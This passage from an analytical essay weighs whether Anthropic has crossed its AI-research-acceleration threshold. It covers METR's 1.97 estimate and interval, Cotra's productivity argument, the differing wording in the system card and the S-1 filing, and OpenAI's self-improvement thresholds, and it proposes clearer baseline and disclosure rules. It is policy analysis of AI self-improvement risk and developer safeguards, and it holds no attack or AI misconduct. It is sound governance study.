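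Doubling the pace is even harder when the comparison is with a world without AI. Taken literally, METR's central figures imply that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 9 points a year, or 7.2 points. The pace without AI would then be 11.8 points a year, and the pace with AI, 19 points, is only 1.6 times that. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to be double the pace without AI. But this assumes that progress would otherwise have continued at least as fast as before. Cotra argues that ideas get harder to find, so the pace might have slowed without AI, which would make AI's contribution larger than this calculation suggests.

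Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. She estimates that researchers need to be about ten times as productive to sustain a doubled pace, which she notes is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report. This match supports her conclusion less than it seems to, because staff estimates are unreliable and her own figure could be much too high or too low. Judging by the published numbers alone, Anthropic seems so near the threshold that it is hard to tell whether it has crossed, and a careful company in that position should probably act as if it has.

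### Two statements in two days

Anthropic had been close to the threshold since the summer. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, where it put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

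METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But a reader of the public report would not have known how close Anthropic was.

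On 26 October, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared its versions. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

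Both statements can be true. The system card is about one model, which Anthropic says is not close to replacing its researchers, while the filing is about the company's rate of progress. Since April, the policy has allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met if it expects that rate to double, even if it has not yet observed this. A company could reasonably say that today's model can't do its researchers' jobs and that next year's models will probably double its pace.

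Critics still have a good case. Zinner objects that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's list of redacted evidence includes forecasts for future models, so readers can't see the basis for the conclusion. Mowshowitz titled his discussion of how the system card treats this threat "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic also made the announcement in a document for investors. Two days later, Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where people who follow its safety commitments would look.

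### What the decision required

In 2025, if a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic would have had to secure it against state-backed attackers, at a minimum, and make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The 2026 policy instead recommends that level of security for the whole industry. Anthropic itself must carry out the security projects, logging, alignment tests, search for jailbreaks and externally reviewed Risk Reports that it had already planned.

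Anthropic had begun much of this before November, and the security projects were under way by April. In the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of the decision and would publish more. Within weeks it also announced that it was delaying its next training run and pausing general releases of new advanced models. The delay and the pause are the most substantial responses so far, but the policy did not require them.

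The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. If Anthropic meets the threshold because of models it hasn't built yet, it may have no current model that crosses it, and a strict reader could argue that the review isn't required. Anthropic should close this gap by requiring the review whenever it meets the threshold, whether because of current models or future ones.

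### How OpenAI defines self-improvement

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists AI self-improvement among the areas to test. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by an agent that is better than human research scientists or by progress that, for several months, is fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024.

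OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the faster generations a lagging one. Its 2025 tests in this area were mostly of models, on tasks such as reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers or replicating published research. Its more recent records of how often agents complete employees' research tasks are better evidence about the High threshold because they come from real work.

OpenAI avoids the argument about which period to use by fixing its baseline at 2024. But a fivefold acceleration is a very late point to require a halt. A company whose pace of progress had doubled, as Anthropic's roughly has, would still be far below Critical on that measure, even though its safety margins were already running out twice as fast. On a plain reading, models that write most of a company's code are probably at or near High.

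### Making the next decision easier to check

A developer with a threshold like Anthropic's could publish the baseline as a number, along with the models that set the old pace, the index it used and the points gained per year. It would recalculate the baseline if the index changed. Outsiders could then argue about whether the baseline was right before anyone knew which answer would be convenient.

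A company also needs to say in advance how it will treat an uncertain result. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 neither shows that progress has doubled nor rules it out. Anthropic's 2025 rule required the company to show that it was below the threshold, so this result would have counted as a crossing. Under the current policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, so the decision is left to the company's judgement. A better rule might be that the threshold is met if the main estimate is above 1.75 and an outside assessor thinks AI is probably the main cause. The exact number is arbitrary, but under this rule METR's published findings would have been enough to decide on 5 November whether the threshold was met.

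A system card can cover whether a model could replace researchers, but the company's pace of research needs a separate report every few months, even when there is no new model to sell. This is because internal models that never reach the public can speed up research.

A developer can't wait for the trend to become clear. If the pace of progress doubles in January and the index takes six months to show it, the company has already made a normal year's progress by the end of June. Anthropic was therefore right to let expectations count. But forecasts can be badly wrong. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A company could give its forecasts to an outside assessor when it makes them and publish them once they are too old to help competitors, so that everyone can see how accurate they were. It could also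 start building the next safeguards when it puts the chance of crossing the threshold within six months at, say, one in four, so that they would be ready early if the forecast was too high.
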